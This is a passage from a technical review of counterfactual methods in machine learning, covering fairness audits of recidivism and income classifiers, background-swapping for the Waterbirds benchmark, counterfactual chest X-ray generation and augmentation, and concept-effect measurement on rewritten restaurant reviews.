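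| Restriction on the graphs | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Nothing causes A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A has no direct effect on X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

One correct restriction can make a vague result informative. But an auditor who wrongly ruled out the arrow from A to X₁ would find almost no discrimination, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

Valério and colleagues then audited three classifiers that predict reoffending from court records in Broward County, Florida. None used race as an input. Assuming that nothing causes race, age or sex, logistic regression would have changed its prediction to "will reoffend" for 26.5% (interval 24.5% to 29.1%) of the white defendants it had classed as safe, had they been Black. For a random forest, the average was 42.2% (interval 41.7% to 42.3%).

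Restricting the causal graphs changed the conclusion of an audit of income classifiers on census data. Without restrictions, the audit suggested no discrimination by sex, but with great uncertainty. When sex, age, race and native country could only be causes, it found unfairness to women with high confidence. The result varied less across the restricted graphs even though the arrows leading from sex varied more, perhaps because different causal paths can add up to a similar total effect.

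The intervals cover only uncertainty about the graph. The method assumes there are no hidden common causes, and the two audits of real data also used linear equations. For one classifier that predicts reoffending, the interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%. This means the graphs agreed, but the figure may not be accurate to a tenth of a point.

The developer of a new model can avoid some of this uncertainty by using only features that the protected attribute cannot affect. This requires much less causal knowledge, but it may leave no features to predict from. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the entrance-exam scores in the law-school data, so they could not use any observed feature directly.

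## Natural photographs: separating the object from its background

An auditor changes an attribute in an image to test whether a classifier relies on it. An engineer can also train the classifier on the changed images, keeping their original labels, so that it stops relying on the attribute. Much of this work concerns backgrounds. Most photographs of cows also contain grass, so a classifier may learn to recognise the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

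### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, but in the test data each kind is split evenly between water and land.

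In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) drew four new backgrounds for each bird, two of water and two of land. The table gives the number of training pictures before and after adding the new ones.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 → 10,862 | 184 → 7,548 |
| Waterbirds | 56 → 2,204 | 1,018 → 3,166 |

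In the original data, the rule "water means waterbird" is right for 4,516 of 4,756 pictures, or 95%. Ordinary training reduces the average error, and the rule gets only 240 pictures wrong. Water is also easier to detect than the features that distinguish a gull from a crow. On the test data, the rule is right only half the time, and it is wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

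After the additions, the rule is right for 59% of the training pictures, which is worse than always answering "landbird" (77%). In the new pictures alone, 22.6% of the birds are waterbirds on either background, so the background carries no information about the label:

P(waterbird | water) = P(waterbird | land) = P(waterbird)

Each new picture results from a do-intervention that changes the background and leaves the bird as it was. Keeping the old label is correct only if the background does not affect which kind of bird it is. This causal assumption comes from the researchers rather than from the original pictures, which would fit a label meaning "scene with water" almost as well.

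### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) presents an early generator that sets such factors independently. It depends on a GAN from 2018 and is now outdated, but its design is easy to follow and one of its control experiments is still useful.

The generator has three networks, each with its own class label Y and noise U. One produces a mask M, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The others produce the object's texture F and the background B. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

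x = M × F + (1 − M) × B

During training, all three networks receive the same label and noise, and their combined image must match the one the older GAN generates from those inputs. Additional penalties keep each network to its own task. The mask must cover between 10% and 90% of the image, and the texture must resemble a grid of patches taken from inside the object. The background must contain nothing that a separate object-finding network would detect, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears from it.

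After training, each network can receive a different label. The resulting image might have the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a billion such combinations are possible. The method starts from noise that the researchers chose, so it needs no abduction, but it also cannot alter a given photograph.

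Sauer and Geiger first tested it on handwritten digits. In the training data, a digit's colour indicated its class. In a harder version, the background colour did too, and in a third version, textures replaced the colours. In the test data, only the digit's shape indicated its class. The table gives test accuracy. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training data | Coloured digit | Coloured digit and background | Textures |
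|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus images from an ordinary GAN | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Plus recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary GAN supplied extra images in which colour still matched the class, and they hardly helped.

Sauer and Geiger chose shape as the feature the classifier should rely on. They also showed how to check this choice if data from several sources are available. They trained one classifier on each factor and varied how closely the colours followed the class, from 90% to 100%. Only shape had a stable relation to the label. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

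On ImageNet the benefit was smaller, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The classifier averaged separate outputs for shape, texture and background. To measure its reliance on the background, Sauer and Geiger used a simpler nine-class test and compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on random backgrounds. The gap narrowed from 7.3 to 3.3 points. However, 2.8 of those 4 points came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones, so the classifier had mostly lost the help of a familiar background without becoming much better at recognising the object.

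### Redrawing the surroundings

Current methods start from real photographs. Yadav and colleagues use one pre-trained model to find the bird in each photograph and another to trace its outline. A diffusion model then fills in everything outside the outline from a written description, such as a misty lake at sunrise or a dense forest. They paste the original bird back in and discard the picture if the detector can no longer find the bird.

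They use these pictures first to train the encoder, without labels. Two versions of the same bird on different backgrounds form a pair, and the encoder learns to give them similar representations. For a picture m with partner p, the loss is

−log [exp(s(m, p)/τ) / sum over n ≠ m of exp(s(m, n)/τ)]

where s is the similarity of two representations and τ, set to 0.2, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is low when m is much closer to its partner than to the other pictures in the batch. Since the partners share a bird and differ in background, an encoder that represented mainly the background would do badly.

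Yadav and colleagues then train the classifier with GroupDRO, an existing method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error. It requires a background label for every training picture. They weight the groups equally for the first two rounds, called the warm-up. They also change the early layers more slowly than the later ones to preserve what the encoder has learned. The table shows the results on Waterbirds, including versions with one component removed.

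| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| DDB, which redraws the object with a diffusion model | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| LISA, which blends pairs of images | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| GroupDRO alone | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| DaC, which recombines parts of existing images | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Generative randomization, complete | 92.5% | 95.4% |
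| – without the paired training | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| – without the warm-up | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| – without slower early layers | 85.8% | 92.2% |

The complete method gains 21.7 points over ordinary training but only 0.1 points over DaC, which is less than the variation between runs. Without the paired training, a classifier given the generated pictures did worse than GroupDRO alone. Yadav and colleagues conclude that adding such pictures is not enough and that the encoder must explicitly learn to ignore the background. The ablation does not include the opposite comparison, paired training on ordinary crops of the original photographs, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on the new backgrounds.

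The 240 exceptions in the original data help all these methods. Roder and Schweighofer (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026) removed them, so that every waterbird in training was on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% with ordinary training, from 82.2% to 27.6% with GroupDRO and from 90.7% to 15.1% with DFR. GroupDRO and DFR can give rare examples more weight, but only if the data contains some.

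Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, reached 92.2% without the exceptions. They roughly marked the bird in 287 pictures and trained a small network to find it in the rest. The method cuts out each bird, fills the hole, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds from other pictures. Marking too much of the picture as bird did little harm, but marking too little caused a large drop, presumably because pieces of bird stayed in the background and still indicated the label.

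GroupDRO alone scores 91.6% in one of these papers and 82.2% in the other, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that Roder and Schweighofer did not use background labels to decide when to stop training.

They also tested large pre-trained models without further training. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background. But on a test with dogs in unusual places, CLIP often beat the methods trained for the task.

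### Learning from misleading counterfactuals

Swapping backgrounds requires someone to suspect the background. Counterfactual knowledge distillation instead uses the classifier's own counterfactuals to find out what it relies on. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call the classifier the student, and add a teacher who checks the counterfactuals. The loop has four steps:

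1. Change a training image until the student gives a different output.
2. Show the teacher both images. The teacher decides whether the feature that defines the label has changed.
3. If it has, discard the new image. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with its original label.
4. Train the student further on the enlarged data.

Suppose the student is trained to detect blond hair on data in which nearly all blond people are women. To change its prediction from "blond" to "not blond", the generator might make a woman look like a man and leave her hair blond. The teacher labels the new picture "blond" because the hair has not changed. Adding the picture to the training data with that label gives the student another example of a blond man, of which the original data had few.

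The teacher can be a person or an oracle, which is another classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Most of the experiments used an oracle, so the information about which feature matters came from data that a real user would usually lack. On a simple artificial task, a human teacher also improved the student, though less than the oracle did.

Generating the counterfactuals was slow, at about 50 seconds for each face. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, generate about 14 a second with a disentangled diffusion autoencoder, DiDAE. A large pre-trained model encodes the image as a latent representation z, and a dictionary supplies directions v_k in the latent space, for example one for sex and one for hair colour. If c_k is the image's position along direction k, the edit is

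z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k)v_k

The new position c_k′ is the highest or lowest found in a set of real images, whichever should move the student towards the other output. A diffusion model then generates the new image from z′ and the noise recovered from the original. The dictionary contains no causal links, so changing one direction does not affect the others, which suits the aim of breaking a correlation.

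Bender, Kunz and colleagues measure success by gain, the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

Accuracy here is the average over the groups. On blond hair, DiDAE had a gain of 35.5%, compared with 23.4% for the slower generator. On the artificial task, in which the student must judge the brightness of a square and ignore the brightness behind it, the slower generator did better, with 90.6% against 77.0% for DiDAE. An earlier version of DiDAE, which Bender and Morik (2026) presented in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, had a gain of only 20.4% on blond hair. The later version changed the size of the edits and how it recovers the noise.

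DiDAE also reduces the number of judgments the teacher has to make. All edits along one direction should change the same thing, so the teacher can judge each direction once from a collage of examples. This worked as well as judging every image on the square task, but on blond hair it lowered the gain from 32.7% to 20.9% in the run compared, because the directions were less cleanly separated.

In a test on real photographs of crocodiles and lizards, the loop raised average group accuracy from 57% to 64%. In another test, Bender, Kunz and colleagues searched a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for those that changed the output of a classifier for freight and passenger cars. They found a previously unreported shortcut in which a view down a railway track, even an empty one, led the classifier to output "freight car". One round of correction raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This improvement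 is based on very few images, since the classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test pictures with tracks.

### Predicting the change instead of ignoring it

Training an encoder to ignore every edit would be a mistake if some edits remove the object itself. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, therefore train an encoder to make the effect of an edit predictable. They start from I-JEPA, a method that hides parts of an image and predicts their representation from the visible parts. Their extension also compares the representation Z of an image with the representation Z_CF of an edited copy, and trains a predictor to estimate the difference:

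ΔZ = Z_CF − Z

The edits cover the centre of a flower, or blur or tint the background. On a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, a simple classifier using the new encoder reached 78.14% accuracy, compared with 77.55% for both I-JEPA and the pre-trained network. The difference is six of the 1,020 validation images, and Dutta and colleagues do not treat it as statistically significant.

Covering the centre changed the representation by 4.42 on average, compared with 3.48 for tinting the background and 2.83 for blurring it. Dutta and colleagues regard this order as desirable, because the centre should matter more than the background. But they did not measure the same changes in the two older encoders, so the new training may not have caused the difference. The edits also differ in strength and area, which could affect the order. The training objective does not favour this order either, because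 it does not penalise a large response to the background if the predictor can predict it.

### Causal structure or more varied data?

Any of these methods might help just because the classifier sees more, or more varied, images. Three of the papers include a control for this. The middle column below shows the results of adding images or variation without deliberately breaking the link between the label and the misleading feature.

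| Test | Ordinary training | More or varied images | Link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, accuracy | 35.9% | 40.7% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds without exceptions, worst group | 33.4% | 15.9% | 92.2% |
| Brightness of a square, average over groups | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag as the shortcut | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, with sex as the shortcut | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |

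For Waterbirds, the variation consisted of blending images, exchanging patches between them and altering colours. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that this made the model rely more on backgrounds. In the last three rows, Bender, Delzer and colleagues varied the images at random with the same diffusion model that produced their counterfactuals. Across the controls, most of the gain comes from breaking the link, although random variation helped somewhat with smiling.

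Bender, Delzer and colleagues also tried a teacher who decided at random, and the student's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the teacher's knowledge causes the improvement. This control is weaker than the others because a random teacher also adds images with wrong labels, which would damage any classifier.

Breaking the link between object and background takes little causal modelling. AutoBackSwap uses no structural equations or abduction, and filling the hole behind the bird with the picture's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered the score by only about two points. The essential causal knowledge is which feature defines the label and which can vary freely.

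That division is unusually clean in Waterbirds because its makers also cut and pasted the test pictures together. In a real photograph, water also affects the bird, which may be swimming, wet or half submerged. Results on real photographs are less clear. Yadav and colleagues trained a classifier on cats indoors and dogs outdoors, then tested it on both animals on shelves. Their method's worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best earlier method, and varied by about two points between runs. For foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, it was 87.4%, compared with 87.3% for DFR, which generates no images.

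## Chest X-rays: counterfactual images as training data

Engineers can easily swap an image's background, but they can't cut a patient's sex or the make of the scanner out of an X-ray. A generator has to learn what these attributes look like from existing scans, which contain the same correlations that engineers want to break with the new images.

X-ray datasets record attributes such as sex, race, age, disease, scanner and beam direction. Some of these are correlated for medical reasons. In CheXpert, a large American collection, people with a pleural effusion are 63.1 years old on average, and people without one are 58.7. Other correlations come from how hospitals collect the scans. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray in bed, with the beam entering from the front, so beam direction is a clue to how ill they are. A hospital that sends its emergency patients to one machine creates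 a similar correlation between scanner and disease. Classifiers can exploit these correlations because X-ray images contain information about many of the patient's attributes. On the MIMIC-CXR scans, networks detected sex with an AUC of 99.6% and race with an AUC of 93.8%.

### Why changing sex can make a patient look healthier

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024) that the extra training with classifiers that makes the hierarchical autoencoder make the requested changes also causes attribute amplification. When the generator changes one attribute, it also strengthens others that should stay the same. For example, a healthy man's X-ray redrawn as a woman's may look healthier than the original. This contradicts the study's causal graph, which assumes that sex, race and disease do not affect one another.

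The extra training rewards the generator when a classifier recognises every attribute on the new image's list, including the unchanged ones. For each attribute the penalty is

−log q

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.65 on the real scan. If the generator changes only the patient's race and leaves the effusion alone, the penalty for disease is 0.43. Making the effusion obvious enough for a probability of 0.95 reduces the penalty to 0.05, so the generator learns to exaggerate it.

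The remedy is to use soft labels for attributes that the intervention should not affect. The target for disease becomes the classifier's own estimate on the real scan, and the penalty becomes

−[0.65 log q + 0.35 log(1 − q)]

This is lowest at q = 0.65, so exaggerating the effusion now incurs the right penalty. The original penalty still applies to changed attributes and those downstream of them.

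To measure amplification, Xia and colleagues trained classifiers on real X-rays and ran them on counterfactual ones. If the AUC for an unchanged attribute is higher on the counterfactual X-rays than on the real ones, the generator has made that attribute stand out more. Each cell below gives three AUCs, in order, without extra training, with the original extra training, and with soft labels.

| Attribute changed | Race | Sex | Disease |
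|---|---|---|---|
| None (real scans) | 93.8% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Race | 68.9 / 99.0 / 98.7% | 99.6 / 99.7 / 99.5% | 94.2 / 96.4 / 94.3% |
| Sex | 92.4 / 97.1 / 93.3% | 92.8 / 99.8 / 99.7% | 94.0 / 97.8 / 94.5% |
| Disease | 93.7 / 97.3 / 93.8% | 99.2 / 99.7 / 99.6% | 70.6 / 97.9 / 98.1% |

Changing sex in the image raised the AUC for disease by 3.6 points with the original training and by 0.3 with soft labels. Both training methods still exaggerate the changed attribute, because soft labels do not apply to it.

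In a second experiment, more relevant to augmentation, Xia and colleagues trained new classifiers on counterfactuals alone and tested them on real X-rays. With sex-changed images from the generator given the original extra training, a sex classifier reached an AUC of only 79.6%, although a classifier trained on real scans had recognised the sex in those images almost perfectly. An image can pass the effectiveness test and still be poor training material. Soft labels raised the AUC to 90.0%. With disease-changed images from the generator without extra training, a disease classifier scored 30.4%, worse than guessing, presumably because many images kept their old appearance but received the opposite label. Soft labels raised this to 90.0% too, still 4.2 points below training on real scans.

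Soft labels enforce the assumed graph without testing whether it is correct. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer asked whether it was right to suppress a link between sex and disease that might have an unknown genetic cause. Xia and colleagues replied that the assumed graph would then be wrong, but that a generator should follow the graph its users specify.

### Guiding changed and unchanged attributes separately

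Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any extra training, because of guidance. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the attributes c and once with the attributes left blank (∅). Ordinary guidance multiplies the difference by a strength ω:

ε = ε(∅) + ω[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

A strength of 1 exaggerates nothing. A strength of 3 triples the effect of the attributes, and because c contains all of them, it strengthens disease along with sex. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, split the list in two and give each part its own strength:

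ε = ε(∅) + ω_aff[ε(c_aff) − ε(∅)] + ω_inv[ε(c_inv) − ε(∅)]

Here c_aff contains the changed attributes and everything downstream of them, and c_inv contains the rest. The network receives each part with the other left blank. Suppose that, at one pixel, the new value for sex contributes 0.2 to the estimate and the unchanged disease contributes 0.1. Ordinary guidance at strength 3 turns these into 0.6 and 0.3. With ω_aff = 3 and ω_inv = 1.2, they become 0.6 and 0.12.

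The user can set the strengths after training, but each step requires three network evaluations instead of two. The derivation assumes that the two groups of attributes are independent given the noisy image. Training also never included partly blank attribute lists, although Xia and colleagues noticed no systematic faults from this.

The table shows how much the AUC changed, in percentage points, when guidance strength rose from 1 to 3 in a test of the method on 1,500 MIMIC-CXR scans. Each cell gives the change under ordinary guidance first, then under factored guidance with ω_inv = 1.2.

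| Attribute changed | Sex | Race | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | +7.5 / +7.6 | +17.3 / −1.1 | +10.7 / +0.6 |
| Race | +4.7 / −1.1 | +24.7 / +27.3 | +9.0 / +1.3 |
| Disease | +5.3 / +0.6 | +15.5 / +1.0 | +17.8 / +18.8 |

Factored guidance changed the requested attribute at least as strongly as ordinary guidance and left the others almost unchanged. It also made changes easier to undo. When disease was changed and then changed back, the LPIPS distance from the original scan was 0.216, compared with 0.287 for ordinary guidance. In mammograms, ordinary guidance towards a different breast density also added circular skin markers, but factored guidance did not.

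The baseline in this table is the diffusion model at strength 1, not real X-rays. When sex was changed at strength 1, the AUC was 88.8% for disease and 75.6% for race, compared with 93.8% and 86.4% on real scans. These unchanged attributes had already become harder to detect, so part of the rise under ordinary guidance only restored them. But the AUCs rose past the real-scan values, to 99.5% for disease and 92.9% for race. Factored guidance left them at 89.4% and 74.5%, close to the baseline but still below the values for real scans.

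The same baseline makes soft labels look worse than they are. The paper's comparison lists a 5.7-point rise in disease for the soft-label autoencoder when sex changes. Adding that to 88.8% gives exactly the 94.5% reported in 2024, which was only 0.3 points above the figure for real scans. There is strong evidence that factored guidance improves on ordinary guidance, but not that it improves on soft labels.

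Users must also group the attributes themselves and find suitable strengths by trial and error. When ω_inv was 1, for example, the unchanged attributes faded further.

### Pairs that differ only in the scanner

Researchers can also use counterfactual images to train an encoder to ignore irrelevant differences between images. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to differences between scanners in *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, and extended the work later that year in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*. A classifier trained mostly on one manufacturer's scans often does worse on another's, because scanners and their software affect the whole image.

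SimCLR is a standard way to train an encoder without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its brightness, and trains the encoder to represent them similarly. These alterations imitate a change of scanner poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues instead pair each real scan with a counterfactual that shows the same patient on a randomly chosen scanner, then apply the usual alterations to both. They use the same loss that Yadav and colleagues used for birds on different backgrounds.

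The causal graph for the mammograms has one arrow, from scanner to image. The graph for the X-rays also includes sex. Everything else that affects the image, including disease, is part of the noise term, so the generator needs no disease labels. But if one scanner is used mostly for sicker patients, the noise term is no longer independent of the scanner, and the generator may learn to change signs of disease along with the scanner's style. The encoder would then learn to ignore those signs.

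Roschewitz and colleagues used five public datasets. They trained X-ray encoders on PadChest, a Spanish collection from two scanners, and mammogram encoders on EMBED, an American collection in which one of six scanners produced 90% of the images. They held out one of the other EMBED scanners for testing. They also tested the encoders on scans from elsewhere, using CheXpert and RSNA Pneumonia for X-rays and the Vietnamese VinDr-Mammo for mammograms. The tasks were detecting pneumonia and classifying breast density. The table shows gains over ordinary SimCLR when a simple classifier used the unchanged encoder.

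| Test scans | Labelled scans | Gain in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest, Imaging scanner | 3,249 | 2.5 |
| PadChest, Philips scanner | 3,249 | 0.6 |
| EMBED, Clearview CSM (rare in training) | 2,230 | 3 |
| CheXpert, unseen in encoder training | various | 1 to 2 |
| VinDr-Mammo, unseen in encoder training | 560 to 1,121 | 4 to 6 |

The gains were largest for rare and unseen scanners and when few scans were labelled. When the encoder was trained further on tens of thousands of labelled scans, all the methods often performed about equally well. The pairing also worked with DINOv2, a newer training method, although with a fixed encoder and more labels it did slightly worse than ordinary DINOv2 on CheXpert.

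A control used the same real and generated images but treated them as unrelated instead of pairing them. Its gains were smaller and less consistent, so the pairing matters and not only the extra images. Pairing helps because it leaves less information about the scanner in the encoder's output, though still a good deal. A classifier could identify the scanner with 85% accuracy from the ordinary mammogram encoder's output and 87% from the control's, but only 68% with pairing.

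Roschewitz and colleagues also varied the quality of the mammogram generator. A scanner classifier recognised the requested scanner in 49% of the images from a barely trained version, 77% from the standard one, and 96% after extra training with a classifier. Training with images from even the weakest version matched or beat ordinary SimCLR. On the rarest scanner, the generator's extra training raised the AUC by a further 0.5 to 4 points. Amplification was less of a risk here because the scanner was the only attribute in the graph, so there was no label meant to stay unchanged that the extra training could exaggerate.

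The same approach works with sex in place of the scanner. Pairing each X-ray with its opposite-sex counterfactual narrowed the gap in pneumonia detection between men and women on all three X-ray datasets. For women in CheXpert, the AUC rose by 5 points with 1,381 labelled scans. On RSNA Pneumonia, the gap narrowed partly because results for men got slightly worse.

All these generators need many scans with recorded attributes, which smaller hospitals lack. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt a generator trained on one X-ray collection to another by retraining a small part of it. In one example, 10% of the new collection was enough for controlled changes of sex. They report that the counterfactuals can reveal and reduce a disease classifier's reliance on a shortcut. They also found that the hierarchical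 autoencoder often altered a patient's apparent sex when it was meant to change only the beam direction. A classifier detected the original sex in 73% of the autoencoder's images, compared with 93% to 95% for the other methods.

### An artificial link between sex and disease

None of these experiments shows whether the causal graph itself helps. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) tested this in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, using CheXpert and a graph in which age affects pleural effusion, and both affect lung volume. Sex is another attribute of the image, but has no arrows to or from the other three variables.

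The study compared three ways of choosing a new image's attributes. Suppose a 70-year-old has an effusion, and the generator should produce an X-ray of the same person without one.

- **Deterministic** conditioning changes the effusion and keeps every other attribute, so the lungs stay as small as before.
- **Undirected** conditioning draws the other attributes from p(age, lung volume | no effusion). The lungs become larger, but the person also tends to become younger, because people without effusions are younger on average.
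- **Causal** conditioning follows abduction, action and prediction. The lungs become larger and the person stays 70.

The generated images largely followed this pattern. After a change to the effusion, a classifier's estimate of age was off by 9.7 years with undirected conditioning, compared with 3.5 years with deterministic conditioning and 3.8 with causal conditioning.

To create a biased dataset, Ibrahim and colleagues selected scans so that a share b of the men were healthy and the same share of the women had an effusion. At b = 0.5, sex and disease are unrelated. At b = 0.9, nine in ten men are healthy and nine in ten women are ill, so a classifier can do well on the training data by detecting sex. The researchers trained each generator on the biased scans and had it produce one new image per real scan with the proportions reversed, so that at b = 0.9 only one in ten men is healthy and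 one in ten women is ill. The combined images therefore include equal numbers of healthy and ill people within each sex. The researchers then trained an effusion classifier on these combined images and tested it on unbiased real scans.

The new images were either counterfactuals of real scans or fresh samples generated from random latent codes rather than from a patient's scan. In some runs, the researchers also hid most of the attribute labels, so the generator had to infer the missing values. The table gives the classifier's AUC in percent, averaged over b = 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The last row also includes a run with full labels and b = 1. Cells with three numbers give the results for deterministic, undirected and causal conditioning, in that order.

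| Share of labels | No new images | Fresh samples | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.8 / 86.8 / 86.4 | 86.5 / 87.5 / 87.1 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 83.1 / 85.1 / 85.6 | 82.8 / 84.7 / 85.0 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 81.9 / 84.4 / 83.9 | 81.2 / 83.9 / 84.0 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 79.9 / 81.7 / 82.4 | 78.6 / 80.4 / 80.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 79.1 / 80.6 / 81.0 | 76.7 / 78.8 / 79.1 |
| All runs | 78.9 | 80.7 / 82.2 / 82.3 | 79.8 / 81.5 / 81.7 |

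Causal conditioning beat deterministic conditioning by an average of 1.7 AUC points with fresh samples and 1.9 with counterfactuals. But it beat undirected conditioning by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the direction of the arrows in the causal graph added almost nothing. The advantage over deterministic conditioning nearly disappeared when all the labels were available. This may be because the causal and undirected generators could use the relations between attributes to fill in missing labels, while the deterministic one had only the image. Much of the difference may therefore come from better labels rather than better counterfactuals.

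Fresh samples outperformed counterfactuals by 0.6 to 0.9 points overall, but with full labels, counterfactuals did slightly better for two of the three kinds of conditioning. Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between realism and variety. Counterfactuals looked more realistic, but each is a variation on an existing patient's scan, so a small labelled set yields little variety.

### How much of the bias the new images removed

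With full labels and no new images, strengthening the link between sex and disease from b = 0.5 to b = 0.95 lowered the classifier's AUC from 91.4% to 81.8%. Adding causal counterfactuals, the most effective of the new images, raised it to 84.3%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. At b = 1, when every man was healthy and every woman ill, the AUC was 50.3%, and fresh samples raised it to at most 51.8%. A generator trained without images of men with an effusion cannot separate the features of the disease from those of the patient's sex.

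Much of the benefit with few labels did not come from breaking the link. With 1% of the labels, fresh samples with causal conditioning raised the AUC by 8.9 points at b = 0.5, where there was no link to break, but by only 3.4 points at b = 0.95.

The direction of the arrows mattered more for fairness between age groups. Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on biased CheXpert scans with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Without new images, the AUC differed by 8.7 points between the best and worst age groups. The table shows the gap after augmentation.

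| Conditioning | Fresh samples | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Undirected | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Causal | 5.2 | 6.7 |

Undirected conditioning reduced the gap least because it redraws age whenever it changes the disease. This produces many healthy young patients and ill old ones, which strengthens the existing link between age and effusion. Causal conditioning avoids this, but so does deterministic conditioning, which needs no causal graph.

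A wrong graph can remove the causal method's advantage. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, for which they had written the true equations. With the correct graph, causal conditioning was always best or statistically tied for best. When they reversed the arrows, causal conditioning did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods on every intervention. They suggest deterministic or undirected conditioning for anyone unsure of the graph.

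## Restaurant reviews and job applications: how a concept moves a language model

People can write counterfactual texts by hand, for example by making the rude waiter in a restaurant review friendly, but they cannot draw the X-ray a patient would have had as the other sex. Researchers can therefore compare their explanations of text models with counterfactual texts that people wrote. More recently, researchers have generated texts from their own causal models, so they know which facts should change.

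In both cases, they measure how a concept C affects a model f by running f on a text x and on its counterfactual version:

effect on one text = f(x with C = c′) − f(x)

average effect = mean of this difference over all texts

The output may be a star rating or a probability for each class. This difference also includes shifts in probability too small to change the class, which the probability of sufficiency leaves out. Both texts must describe the same case, such as the same evening at the same restaurant.

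### Reviews that people rewrote

Abraham et al. (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to edit each review so that it described the food, service, ambiance or noise level positively, negatively or not at all, and to leave everything else unchanged. In the paper's example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled how each text described the four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended edit.

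The ratings let us compare a model's response with that of human readers. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for human readers and for BERT, a 2018 language model the researchers trained to predict the rating.

| Aspect | Human readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

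Abraham and colleagues consider BERT's reactions well aligned with people's. The order is the same, but BERT reacted about 45% more strongly to service than people did.

To score an explanation method, they compared the effect it predicted for each review with the effect they measured on the rewritten one, using three distances. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, norm difference compares only their size, and Euclidean distance (L2) reflects both. Suppose a model has two classes and the true effect is (−0.4, +0.4). An explanation that predicts (−0.2, +0.2) has a cosine distance of 0 and an error of 0.28 on the other two measures. One that predicts (+0.4, −0.4) has a norm difference of 0, even though its direction is the opposite of the true effect's.

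The best method was a simple baseline that looked for another real review with the aspects the rewritten one should have, and took the difference between the model's outputs for the original review and this match. Only two of the six established methods matched the baseline on any measure, and TCAV was not one of them. But the comparison was uneven, because the baseline used the new value of the changed aspect and used predicted labels for all the other aspects, while TCAV received neither.

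### Rewrites by a language model and matches among real texts

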